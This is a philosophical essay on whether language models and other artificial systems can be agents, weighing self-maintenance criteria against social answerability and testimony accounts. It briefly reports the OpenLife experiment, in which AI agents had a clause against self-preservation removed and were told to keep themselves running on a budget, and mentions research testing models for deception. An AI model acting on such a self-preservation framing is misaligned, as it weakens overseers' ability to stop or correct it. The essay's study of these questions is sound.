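Normativity means that outcomes are good or bad for the system itself. Sugar keeps a bacterium's metabolism going and some chemicals damage it, so the bacterium can do well or badly by its own standard, regardless of what an observer wants. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey the law of gravity, a bacterium can fail to reach sugar. This normativity depends on what enactivists call "precariousness", meaning that the system's processes would stop if it did not keep acting to sustain them.

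*A Matter of Time* (2026) groups this definition with other accounts based on goal-directedness, and warns that "agency" distinguishes very little if it applies wherever an observer can identify a preferred state. This is a good objection to calling a thermostat an agent because it "prefers" 20 degrees. It is weaker against Barandiaran and colleagues, who require the preferred state to matter to the system's own continuation. Their definition excludes the thermostat, since it lasts just as long in a cold room.

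The remaining condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system is the source of its exchanges with the environment. This is harder to define than it looks. One could say that an agent supplies the energy for its movements, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and still acts. One could look for statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings, but someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way for most of the descent. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker idea, that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. They write this as:

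- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment affect each other. The third is asymmetrical because, during some interval T, the system's own state changes p, one part of those conditions. The diver's muscles make this change when she leaves the edge, and gravity then pulls her down.

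A bacterium swims towards sugar by changing how often its flagella, the rotating threads that propel it, reverse direction. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and keeps going for three seconds when the sugar is increasing but for only one second when it is decreasing. One run of each kind takes it 60 micrometres towards the sugar and 20 away, a net gain of 40. It needs no map and registers only rising and falling concentrations.

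Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, points out that a whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule yet may set millions of people travelling to another country, while pushing the same bodies there would take at least a billion joules. Such a difference in energy can't be the mark of agency, because a finger on a light switch also releases far more energy than it supplies.

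Barandiaran and colleagues apply their conditions to five cases, and only the bacterium meets all three:

| Case | Maintains itself | Source of the interaction | Serves a norm of its own | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
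| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A candle flame is a harder case, since it draws in the air that keeps it burning. Tomczyk reports that Ezequiel Di Paolo answers it by distinguishing persistence from adaptivity, the ability to respond to worsening conditions in a way that improves them. A flame lacks adaptivity because when it runs short of wax, it burns lower but does nothing to find more. The octopus's severed arm fails the earlier condition of individuality because it can't keep itself alive.

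These conditions concern what goes on inside a system, so nobody could apply them from a video recording alone. But none of them refers to a belief, a desire or an experience, so the criterion is non-internalist in the sense used here. Barandiaran and colleagues present it as a way to study agency without first settling disputes about minds.

### Why language models fail the test

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions to language models. Its argument relies on the details of how such a model works, with OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) as the example.

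GPT-3 divides a text into "tokens", which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257. It converts each token into a list of 12,288 numbers and passes these lists through 96 successive blocks of calculation, which relate the tokens to one another. The result is a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the procedure with the longer text.

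The numbers that control these calculations, the model's parameters, start out random. In training, the model predicts the next token of an existing text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Developers then train the model further on examples of particular tasks and on people's ratings of its answers. The parameters stay fixed while the model is in use.

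On individuality, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that people and their tools keep a language model in existence, and that its own activity neither produces nor affects it. GPT-3's parameters are the same after it writes a thousand pages as they were before. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the parameters, the text passing through them, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

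During training, the errors in a model's predictions determine how its parameters change, which could be seen as the model helping to produce itself, but a separate program measures the errors and makes the changes. The parameters also don't decay when training stops. They can sit in a file on a disk for years without any activity by the model, whereas an active bacterium would soon fall apart if its metabolism stopped.

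On normativity, they point out that developers set the standard of success in training, the "loss function", and that nothing happens to the model if it gives a wrong answer. They accept that its output is "purpose-structured", because it learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose, and "purpose-bounded", because later training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise concludes that language models have no standards of success of their own.

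Whether success now affects a system's survival matters more than whether the standard for success came from outside. Natural selection shaped the bacterium's way of finding food long before any particular bacterium existed, but each bacterium still needs to find food to survive. A model that answers badly persists as well as one that answers correctly, unless somebody decides to delete it.

Barandiaran and Almendros also write that ChatGPT lacks the "concern or awareness for goal achievement" that makes an operation purposeful. If they mean awareness literally, they have added an internal criterion that their model bacterium might fail too. Their argument doesn't need this criterion, because the absence of precariousness is enough.

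They find that language models partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and it keeps no internal state from one step to the next. But each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so it helps create the situation it then responds to. Software that gives a model tools, stored notes and a plan extends this effect. They compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs to pursue a goal.

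Some of their evidence concerns systems from 2023 to 2025. They cite weak results on planning and on tests of AI agents, and say that a model doesn't notice its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look. That last claim is hard to reconcile with their own account of "reasoning" models, which developers train to check intermediate steps. The claim that nothing remains after a conversation also fits a bare model better than newer systems with memory and tools. But these changes mostly affect the case against asymmetry. A model that corrects its own mistakes still doesn't depend on correcting them to continue existing, so the case against individuality and normativity holds up much better.

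### Talking libraries

Barandiaran and Almendros reject "social relationism", the view that language models could become agents if society agreed to treat them as agents. They say that whether a system is an agent, like whether it is conscious, depends on how it is built, how it works and how it interacts with its surroundings. They leave the detailed argument to the philosopher Steve Torrance. Their own reasoning assumes that agency is a kind of organisation, which someone who thinks it is a social status would dispute.

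They propose to call language models "interlocutor automata". An automaton carries out a long series of operations without human help, but does not set its own norms. A language model can also hold a conversation and gives its user access to the enormous body of writing it was trained on, so they describe it as a "library-that-talks". On their account, a person who summarises a report performs an action, while a machine that does the same task performs an operation, because only the person's purpose is her own.

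The conversation can still be a real experience for the user. People often imagine how an absent friend would answer them, and they can imagine a partner in the same way around the actual words a chatbot supplies. Barandiaran and Almendros call this imagined partner a phantom. They also reverse Floridi's phrase "agency without intelligence" and suggest that language models are better understood as collective intelligence without agency.

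### People with devices, and groups

The criterion would be less useful if it applied only to single organisms. Tomczyk tests it on systems that contain living people but are not themselves alive. Her first example is a person solving a problem with a phone or computer. The person's actions and the device's responses affect each other, so the two can be regarded as a single system. She argues that this system meets the criterion because it sets its own boundary, starts its own activity and pursues something of value to it.

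She grants that it passes because of the person, who supplies the motive and the value. The phone helps carry out the task. Someone who drafts a letter with a language model might therefore form an agent together with it, but that would not be evidence for or against the model itself being an agent.

The system's boundary is also a problem, because Tomczyk accepts that observers may draw it differently for different purposes. He cites an argument by Fred Cummins about the kitten. If the observer counts mother and kitten as one system, the source of the kitten's movement is inside the system, and all three conditions seem to be met. But individuality was supposed to pick out systems whose separation from their surroundings doesn't depend on an observer. If any useful grouping will do, the criterion loses its main advantage over the ones based on description. A stricter reading would require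 the person and the phone to keep each other going, which they usually don't, since the phone does not decay when its owner puts it down and the owner survives without it.

Social groups come closer to maintaining themselves. A club makes rules, its members follow and enforce them, and the club continues because they do. John Mingers objects that an autopoietic system has to produce its own components, whereas a group doesn't produce its members. Members can also leave, or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had tried to avoid this difficulty by treating communications, not people, as the components. On his account, one message leads to another, and the series of messages keeps the group going. Mingers replies that Luhmann doesn't explain how messages produce messages without people to write and understand them.

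Tomczyk concludes that some groups are agents, though their living members carry out the activities that meet the conditions. Her conclusion seems reasonable for an organisation that would dissolve if it stopped recruiting, earning money and enforcing its rules. It is less convincing for a queue, which she borrows from Dave Elder-Vass as an example of a group whose norms influence its members. A queue has rules, but it does nothing to keep itself going, and nothing has gone wrong for it when it ends because everyone has been served.

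### Building something that maintains itself

Enactivists disagree about whether a machine could be an agent. According to the *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), the strict view ties autonomy to metabolism and so tends to exclude current artificial systems, while a more permissive view allows synthetic forms of self-maintenance. Barandiaran and colleagues take the permissive view. They hold that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and that a network of habits or patterns of brain activity might also sustain itself in the required way.

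The field of artificial life tries to reproduce the characteristic features of living things in software, robots or chemistry. Barandiaran and colleagues observed in 2009 that its models usually covered only half of what agency needs. Chemical models showed how a simple cell could form and maintain itself but left out its behaviour, while robots behaved but did not maintain themselves. To build an agent, researchers would have to combine the two, so that the system's behaviour helps to sustain the organisation that makes that behaviour possible.

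*Robot Metabolism* (2024) describes a step towards self-maintenance in robots made of modules called Truss Links. These robots can take in parts from their surroundings and from other machines. Separate modules assembled themselves into a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined to form a larger shape. When an impact broke a structure apart, it could recover its form. The robots need a continued supply of suitable parts, but this doesn't rule them out as agents, since animals also depend on substances that only other organisms make. A more serious gap is that a robot could recover its shape without maintaining the processes its activity depends on.

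A robot vacuum that returns to its dock secures its own energy, but this is not enough either. If it runs out of power under a sofa, it stays intact and works again once somebody charges it. Suppose instead that a robot replaced its worn parts, including those that do the repairs, and moved into sunlight to power this work. If it stayed in the shade too long, the repairs would stop and it would gradually wear out. Shade would then be bad for the robot itself, and the robot would be the source of its own movement towards the light. On the permissive view, this robot should count as an agent. It would not matter that engineers had designed it, just as it doesn't matter that the bacterium inherited its organisation. A defender of the strict view would still object that the robot assembles itself from finished parts and has no metabolism to produce them.

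It is less clear whether software could qualify. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) propose an engineering test for agency in the use of language. The test requires a body, two-way communication and precariousness. A simulated body is enough if its condition carries over from one encounter to the next and limits what the system can do. In their classification, chat models without memory meet none of the requirements, personal assistants with lasting memory meet only the communication requirement, and six existing systems meet all three. In one of the six, DECIDE-SIM, four AI agents each have a store of power that falls every turn, and an agent shuts down permanently if its power reaches zero.

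This test is much easier to pass than the one in *Defining Agency*. In such a simulation, a programmer has decided that a number will fall and that the agent must stop when it reaches zero. The program's own processes are not running down, and deleting one line of code would let the agent continue indefinitely. Barandiaran and colleagues say that systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside should not serve as models of agency.

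Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) moved the experiment out of the simulation in *OpenLife*. They gave six AI agents memory, internet access and a budget, and charged the budget for each call to the underlying language model. An agent that spent its whole budget would stop running. The agents had no assigned task and could try to earn money online. None earned enough to keep running before its initial balance ran out, after which the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. Over about twelve weeks, the only reported income the agents earned on their own initiative was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of essays that one of them had compiled.

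The agents became more active without prompting, but the researchers had changed the agents' instructions. They removed a clause that told the agents not to pursue self-preservation and described them instead as artificial life. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this change from behaviour that arose by itself, and they don't claim that the agents achieved autopoiesis or had the closed network of processes that autonomy requires. The agents also depended on people to maintain them through the allowance. The bills were real, unlike the falling number in a simulation, but people decided what would happen if the budget ran out and then chose to refill it.

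Barandiaran and Almendros leave open whether some form of digital agency may yet emerge. They expect it to depend on how the processes are organised, not on scale or computing power alone.

### Whether action needs something at stake

A functionalist would say that self-maintenance concerns life, not action. Functionalists define a state by the part it plays in a system, so anything that guides behaviour as a goal does is a goal. A machine that represents its situation, compares its options and carries out a plan would then be acting, even if it depends on people for its electricity. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that language models can easily count as agents on this kind of view, but they reject it because they think it can't distinguish actions from other outputs.

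Human cases give the functionalist some support. A patient whose breathing and nutrition depend entirely on machines still acts when she dictates a letter. A hunger striker acts, although he damages his body by doing so. Conversely, sweating in the heat helps a person maintain herself, comes from her own body and can succeed or fail, yet most people would say it happens to her. Tomczyk accepts that such unconscious processes are actions of the organism, though not of the person. Barandiaran and colleagues list reflexes among the cases their definition leaves unsettled.

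Enactivists' best answer to the hunger striker objection is that people maintain more than their bodies. A person's habits and commitments also form a network that lasts only as long as she keeps acting on it, and a hunger striker may be preserving that network while harming her body. This answer lets the criterion survive the objection but makes it less definite. If commitments can sustain themselves in the relevant sense, it is unclear why the notes that an AI agent writes, rereads and revises could not do so too. To count the notes as self-sustaining, an enactivist would have to show that the notes and the agent's activity depend on each other as closely as a person's habits do, and that the agent's own activity, rather than its operators', keeps both going.

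The enactivists' main reply is that without self-maintenance nothing is at stake for the system. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent must "benefit" or "suffer" from what it does, in a way that matters to its continued activity. These words need not refer to feelings, since a bacterium benefits from sugar in that it survives longer. A chess program is no worse off after losing. People care about the result, so on this view the goal of winning belongs to them.

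This is a good explanation of how something can have interests without having a mind, but it is less clear that a system needs such interests to act. The Parkinson's tremor shows that a movement must be governed by some goal or norm to be an action, but it doesn't show that the norm must come from self-maintenance. A functionalist can say that the tremor is not an action because none of the person's goals guides it. To exclude the chess program, the enactivist must also argue that a goal isn't a system's own if it makes no difference to the system's existence.

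## Criteria based on social standing and answerability

Suppose an insurance company's chatbot tells a customer that her policy covers flood damage when it does not. If an employee had told her this, she could ask for his reasons, hold him to what he said and blame him for misleading her. On social criteria, an agent is something that has a place in such practices. They don't require the chatbot to have a metabolism or, at first sight, a mind.

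People who think agency depends on social standing disagree about what gives something that standing. Some think being treated as an agent is enough. Others think it must also be able to give reasons, keep its commitments and respond to criticism.

### Being treated as an agent

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), come closest to the view that being treated as an agent is enough to be one. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to others rather than a property that an AI model has to some degree. They follow the linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who holds that agency is not a measurable quantity and that researchers should study how people ascribe it in particular places and times. This is easier to observe in languages such as Samoan, where the grammar can mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock"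 and "the boy fell", which gives a clue to whom the speaker regards as an agent.

Timaite and Castelle take their account of the agency that people ascribe from the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers evaluation, entitlement and obligation. An insurance employee, for example, is entitled to tell customers what their policies cover and obliged to get it right, and others may blame him if he doesn't. Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and composition, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any part of accountability, namely the expectation that an agent will return a favour.

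On this view, whether something is an agent can vary with the observer. Timaite and Castelle say that language models are agents for the researchers who test them for deception, because those researchers already assume that a model anticipates other people's behaviour and is obliged to follow instructions. But Timaite and Castelle also say that current AI shows little agency in the relational sense. These claims are hard to reconcile if agency consists only in being treated as an agent, since many users also talk to chatbots as if they were answerable.

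The two claims fit together better if agency is an institutional status, like being married or holding a driving licence. Such a status depends on collective practice, so one person's opinion can't create it. Timaite and Castelle call granting it "social licensing", and their example is California, which has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate. They predict that AI agency will become a coherent idea only when people or the law consistently hold AI systems accountable. But a licensing authority needs some basis for its decision, and California's was presumably how the cars drove, so what a system can do would still matter.

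A more general objection applies to any view that makes being treated as an agent both necessary and sufficient for being one. On such a view, a society that treated some of its members as incapable of acting for themselves would be right about them, because its treatment would make them incapable. But most people would say the society was mistaken about what those members could do.

### Social agency for chatbots

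In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) deny that users' opinions can settle whether a chatbot is an agent. Developers build chatbots that use "I" and refer to histories they don't have, which encourages people to see more agency than there is. Symons and Abumusab still think that chatbots have a minimal kind of social agency, even though they lack intentions and consciousness and aren't open to blame.

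They adapt the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues applied to the bacterium. For individuality, they argue that if a conversation is taking place, it has distinguishable parties, including the chatbot. For asymmetry, they point out that a chatbot shapes the conversation according to its own internal constraints, such as the 23 rules built into DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. They take the condition about norms to be satisfied because the chatbot also adjusts its replies to what people expect in a social setting.

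This agency is limited to certain domains and comes in degrees. A self-driving car may handle a highway well but have little or no social agency. Pedestrians in Lisbon might expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement to let an ambulance through, while pedestrians in San Francisco might be alarmed. The car's software has trouble adapting to such differences.

The three conditions support this account less than they seem to. Barandiaran and colleagues required a system to produce its own boundary and to have norms that matter to its own continuation. Taking part in a conversation requires neither. Symons and Abumusab argue that sceptics beg the question when they say nobody really converses with a chatbot because chatbots aren't agents. That is fair, but assuming that every conversation has an agent on each side begs the question equally.

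Their practical argument is stronger. After a self-driving car crashes, investigators have to separate the software's decisions from the driver's before they can say how far the driver or the developers were at fault. They can do this without blaming the car. However, they would also want to know what the tyres contributed, so having to separate contributions doesn't by itself make each contributor an agent. The software differs from the tyres because it selected one manoeuvre over others, and a functionalist could call that selection an action without mentioning anything social.

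### Participants and objects

P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" gives the best-known account of what it is to treat someone as answerable. People who take the participant attitude towards someone are open to resenting, thanking or forgiving her, while those who take the objective attitude see her as something to manage, train or cure. A customer who resents an employee for lying takes the participant attitude. If she learns that his manager had misinformed him, she has reason to excuse him, but he is still the kind of person she could resent. If he was delirious, it makes more sense to stop arguing and get him a doctor. The Open University's course material on Strawson gives children and addicts as examples of people who are exempt from resentment because of who they are or the condition they are in.

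One could define a social agent as anything towards which the participant attitude is appropriate. The definition needs the word "appropriate" because people get angry with all sorts of things. *Rage Against the Machine* (Blog of the APA, 2023) considers the suggestion that anger at an app is really anger at its designers. Its author doubts that the designers are the only target and isn't convinced that anger at the machine itself is irrational.

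Being angry at something doesn't by itself show that it is answerable. Resentment implies a demand for an explanation, an apology or better behaviour. A printer can't meet that demand, but a chatbot can produce the words of an explanation or apology. Whether that makes it answerable depends on whether answerability requires accepting a norm as binding or only responding to it.

### Responding to norms and owning them

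Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, calls these two capacities norm-sensitivity and norm-responsibility. If a user tells a language model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, the model apologises and uses the right name for the rest of the conversation. It does so because human raters rewarded such replies during training and the correction is now part of its input. In a new conversation it may make the same mistake. The model has responded to the norm of correcting errors, but in Leighton's view it has not taken responsibility for the error.

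To own a claim, a speaker must recognise it as her commitment, admit when it conflicts with the evidence, understand her reasons as a defence of it, and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Leighton argues that reasoning text and stored memories don't give a model this kind of ownership. A model may reason that an action is right in one conversation and wrong in another, without any pressure to reconcile the two conclusions. A memory lets the model retrieve what it said earlier but doesn't commit the model to it.

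Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looked for ownership in an answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He treated the answer as a set of commitments, then made the model use more morally loaded words and gave it an imagined research finding that contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its position, but it didn't clearly withdraw what it had said. One short answer is very little evidence about language models, and many people are reluctant to withdraw a claim too. Still, the method shows that researchers can look for signs of ownership in behaviour.

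Leighton thinks that ownership requires "reflexive self-consciousness", not just behaviour. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) similarly holds that an agent with commitments needs intrinsic intentionality, meaning that its states are about things in their own right and not only because someone interprets them that way. If either is correct, ownership is an internal criterion, and the insurance chatbot would fail it because it lacks a certain kind of mind, regardless of the social standing people gave it.

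Robert Brandom offers a way to avoid this. On his account, a commitment is a status, and people keep track of one another's statuses. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) explain this in *The Testimony Gap* with his example of being a good chess player. Someone can regard herself as good at chess, but whether she has that status depends on the players whose judgement she accepts. Similarly, a speaker owns a claim if others can hold her to it and she accepts their authority to challenge it, which she shows by defending the claim, withdrawing it or acting on it. All of this happens in public, but a critic may doubt that anything could accept another's authority without understanding what it was doing.

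Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a behavioural test for commitment. Investigators choose a goal, such as giving accurate answers, and work out which strategy would serve it best given the system's constraints, such as its memory or time. They then change a constraint and check whether the system switches to the new best strategy. For instance, they might take away the insurance chatbot's search tool and see whether it starts referring difficult questions to a colleague. A system that keeps adapting has a commitment to the goal, at least within the limits they have tested.

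This also lets us compare commitments. Let F be the set of constraints under which someone fails to keep to a goal. One vegan eats meat only when starving, so her F is {starvation}. Another also eats it to avoid offending a host, so his F is {starvation, social pressure}. His set contains everything in hers and more, so her commitment is stronger. If he ate meat only under social pressure, neither set would contain the other and the test wouldn't rank them.

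The test can be applied without finding beliefs inside a neural network, which Fleig-Goldstein considers infeasible for the foreseeable future. But it may measure persistence instead of commitment. An addict can be very resourceful in getting a drug when money or time runs short, even while thinking that she ought to stop. Fleig-Goldstein could reply that she would stop if she had more self-control, which would reveal a commitment to stopping. By this test, she would then have two opposed commitments, and it isn't clear that behaviour alone could show which one she regards as binding.

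### Whether a machine can vouch for what it says

The difference between responding and owning matters in practice in epistemology, the study of knowledge. People learn most of what they know from testimony, by taking someone's word for it. The customer who believes the chatbot about flood damage seems to be doing the same.

According to *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026), most accounts of testimony require the speaker to have a communicative intention, although Jennifer Lackey's later work is an exception. In Paul Grice's classic analysis of such intentions, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends to produce a belief or other response in her audience, intends the audience to recognise that intention, and intends this recognition to be part of their reason for responding. A chatbot without intentions can't meet these conditions.

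Leighton replies that much ordinary language doesn't meet Grice's condition either. A two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want" communicates without intending anyone to recognise her intention. When an official says "I now pronounce you married", the words take effect because of the official's role. These examples show that people can use language without the intentions Grice describes, but not that they can give testimony without them, since neither the child nor the official is offering information for others to believe on their word.

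Almotahari (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about machines from the ethics of conversation in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for each other, which is a form of respect, and people owe respect to those who respect them. If language models were cooperative speakers, people would owe them respect. Almotahari holds that people don't, and concludes that language models are not cooperative speakers. Someone who already suspects that a chatbot deserves respect could instead start from the premise that it is a cooperative speaker and conclude that people owe it respect.

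Sparrow and Flenady argue from responsibility instead of intention. Following Brandom, they hold that to assert something is to act, and that anyone who asserts something is responsible for defending it. Because they think machines can't be responsible for what they do, they conclude that machines can't assert anything, and so can't testify. They compare AI systems to a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from an instrument reading. But the parrot isn't committed to the claim that the thing is coloured, or that it isn't green, so she can't take the parrot's word that it is red.

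Other people, such as the insurer in the flood example, must therefore vouch for a machine before anyone can rely on it as a source of reasons. Sparrow and Flenady say there is a "testimony gap" when nobody is in a position to vouch for a system, for instance because nobody can check how it reached its answer. Holding someone responsible for the answer anyway may be unfair. They think a community can partly close the gap by deciding who is qualified to vouch for which systems, perhaps based on professional membership or a record of good judgement. Vouching doesn't always require a full explanation of how the machine works. But the community may later find that it trusted the wrong system, so the gap never closes completely.

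The argument is valid, but its second premise needs more support than they give it. They mainly cite wide agreement that machines can't be responsible. They explain this by saying that responsibility makes sense only for beings that could feel remorse, and that people recognise remorse through expressive faces and bodies. They concede that this explanation is controversial, but say that any other reason for denying that machines can be responsible would do. If the reason is that machines lack feelings or intentions, the argument relies on an internal criterion and adds little independent evidence.

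They also suggest that ChatGPT can't fully grasp what "red" means because it can't stop at a red light or be responsible for failing to stop. The point about stopping has become less persuasive, since a self-driving car stops at red lights, and an AI agent that reports a fault in a program can go on to repair it. These examples suggest that linking words to actions is an engineering problem that developers can solve, at least in some domains, but they don't show that a system can be responsible for failing to act.

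Two papers describe the same imbalance between people and chatbots without denying that chatbots are useful sources. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) holds that a language model, having learned from what people wrote, inherits the products of human testimony but not the standing of someone who testifies. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), people decide what counts as a correct answer and bear the consequences of relying on it, so responsibility stays with them. Both are plausible descriptions of current practice. But a society could change that practice, and showing that it shouldn't would require another argument.

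Bell recommends leaving the concept of testimony as it is and treating chatbots as if they were testifiers when that helps to answer a question. For example, to work out when to defer to a medical AI system, one can compare it to a human expert and check which relevant features they share. Philosophers can then use what they know about trusting experts without claiming that the system vouches for anything.

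### Artificial epistemic agents

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google, mostly at Google DeepMind, take a more permissive approach. They define an epistemic AI agent as an entity that pursues epistemic goals, such as acquiring information and avoiding error, without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the shared body of knowledge. They leave open whether AI systems form justified beliefs, because they think the systems' effects matter more for ethics and safety.

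Marchal and colleagues expect artificial systems to act as scientists that design experiments, journalists that gather news, and archivists that decide which records remain easy to find. An artificial archivist could influence what later generations know even if nobody accepted its claims on trust. That influence is a good reason to regulate it, and Marchal and colleagues propose that it demonstrate competence, allow others to check its claims, and show intellectual virtues.

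Patton (2019) sets a much higher standard, requiring an epistemic agent to understand the meaning of a theory and of the available alternatives, and to choose among them for reasons, with the aim of gaining knowledge. By this standard, a telescope or thermometer is only a tool, however much it changes what people believe, because it takes no position on any theory.

An AI scientist could satisfy the first definition and fail the second, because they serve different purposes. Marchal and colleagues identify systems whose influence on knowledge needs oversight, while Patton identifies those who can accept or reject a theory, which is closer to what matters for testimony. Google's definition is a functional criterion applied to social effects, since a system could pursue epistemic goals and shape what people know without being answerable to anyone.

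### A company and a small child

Companies are the strongest example for social criteria. An insurer can give reasons for refusing a claim, admit a mistake, pay compensation and change its rules. People hold it to its promises even after every employee who made them has left. Its decisions can also differ from what its members would decide separately. Patton argues the same about scientific communities, which may accept a theory by standards that some of their leading scientists don't share.

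If a company owns its commitments in this way, then owning a commitment doesn't require the owner to be conscious. Few people think that an insurance company has experiences beyond those of its staff. Leighton could answer that a company has the necessary self-awareness through its directors, who understand that the company made a promise and must keep it. An AI agent has no members to understand this on its behalf. The company is therefore good evidence that an answerable agent need not have a mind of its own, but weaker evidence that an agent could be answerable without being made up of members who have minds.

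Small children cause more trouble for these criteria. A two-year-old who grabs another child's toy because she wants to play with it has done something, yet adults don't hold her fully responsible. Brandom describes a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces "The house is on fire". We can tell she doesn't grasp what she has said because she shows no sign of picking up her favourite toy and running. So she can't yet make that assertion, although walking in and speaking are things she does.

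If answerability were necessary for agency, a young child who takes a toy but can't yet answer for what she did wouldn't be an agent. One could reply that adults treat children as participants before they are ready. Strawson observed that parents can't take a purely participant or purely objective attitude towards a young child, since she is gradually becoming able to answer for herself. Adults ask "Why did you do that?" partly to teach her to have an answer. Treating her as an agent can help to make her answerable, but she was already acting when she took the toy. An adult with a severe cognitive disability may never become answerable and can still reach for a cup.

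The more demanding social criteria are therefore better as tests of responsible agency, or of the ability to make assertions, than of agency in general. Even if Sparrow and Flenady are right that machines can't be responsible, a machine might still act without being responsible, as a toddler does. The evidence that it acts would have to come from something else, such as its goals or the way it controls its behaviour.

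The comparison with children also shows what blame is meant to do. A child who is scolded for taking a toy may remember the scolding next time. Timaite and Castelle suggest that blaming a current AI model seems pointless because the model doesn't keep learning from experience. An insurer can correct its chatbot after a complaint, but then it is the company that has responded to the blame.

### Creating agents by declaration

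Timaite and Castelle warn that companies benefit if the public sees AI models as agents, because blame for a failure can then move from the company to the model. They are especially concerned about proposals to give AI systems legal personhood, which could let companies avoid liability for what their products do ("agency washing"). They think legal personhood is unlikely in the near future.

This worry is most serious for the view that being treated as an agent is enough to be one. On that view, a company could create an agent through persuasive advertising and then blame it. The worry is less serious if the system must also be able to answer for what it does. The insurer would then have to show that its chatbot could answer for the mistake about flood damage, and an automatic apology wouldn't show this.

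Even if the system were a genuine agent, the company could still be to blame. Employees are agents, and employers are still often liable for what they do at work. Timaite and Castelle cite legal scholarship that would apply the same principle to an AI agent, which is "inherently insolvent" because it has no money to compensate anyone. Leighton divides responsibility among developers, deployers and users. Developers choose the training data and disclose known limitations, deployers decide where to use the system and with what safeguards, and users decide how far to check its answers. In the flood example, most of the blame would fall on the insurer, because it chose to let the chatbot advise customers about their cover.

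A company can try to escape blame for its chatbot's answer by calling the chatbot an agent, or by saying that nobody could have predicted the answer. A legislature could defeat both excuses by making insurers liable for what their chatbots tell customers, without deciding whether a chatbot acts.

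## The objection that artificial systems might become agents later

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents but allow that a later machine could be one. Many people who judge agency without asking about minds reach the same position. Figà-Talamanca discusses this position as an objection to his own argument that AI systems, like an octopus's arm, are not agents. He writes that someone could defend Floridi and Sanders by pointing out that their criteria require no hidden inner condition and so leave room for an artificial system to develop the characteristics of natural agents. He accepts that this is an advantage over accounts that require a mind. But he replies that Floridi and Sanders also meant their criteria to cover existing machines, and that the criteria give the wrong result for those.

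In this exchange, leaving open the possibility that machines will one day act counts in favour of an account. A critic could just as easily count this against the account, since one that can't rule out machine agency may seem to have missed what separates a machine from an agent.

### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the objection has five steps:

1. Today's artificial systems are not agents because they lack some feature F, which is neither a mental state nor consciousness.
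2. Being artificial does not rule out having F.
3. So a later artificial system could have F.
4. A system that has F, and is otherwise like today's systems, is an agent.
5. So the account does not exclude artificial agents.

Step 4 is easy to overlook. Someone who says that a chatbot isn't an agent because it doesn't maintain itself has named one requirement for agency, but hasn't said that meeting it would be enough. By the test in *Defining Agency*, for example, a cell that merely undergoes osmosis maintains itself but doesn't act. F therefore has to stand for everything on the account's list of requirements that today's systems lack, and the list has to be complete.

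The argument has a weak version and a strong one. According to the weak version, any denial of agency to machines holds only until somebody builds a machine with F. This follows from the five steps and doesn't undermine the account. A definition of powered flight written in 1850 would have applied to birds but to no aeroplanes, and the Wright brothers didn't refute it by building an aeroplane that met it.

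In its strong form, the objection is that an account of agency is defective if an artificial system could come to satisfy it. This follows only with the further premise that no artificial system could ever be an agent. If that were true, such an account would be wrong because it would count a non-agent as an agent. But the premise is what is in dispute, so the critic needs separate support for it. She might instead ask only for an account with stable verdicts that a court could rely on. That is a reasonable request, but a criterion can stay the same while different machines get different results.

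Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, regards the openness as a virtue. He thinks an account of agency should allow for agents with different origins and materials. Otherwise it would have to deny agency to an AI system that behaved and functioned exactly as a human being does, which he finds implausible. He grants that research might show that agency depends on biology, and objects only to making that dependence part of the definition. However, he assumes from the start that artificial agents are conceptually possible, because an account that excluded them couldn't describe how AI systems differ from one another. This is a good reason to want such an account, but it won't persuade a critic who is convinced that there are no artificial agents.

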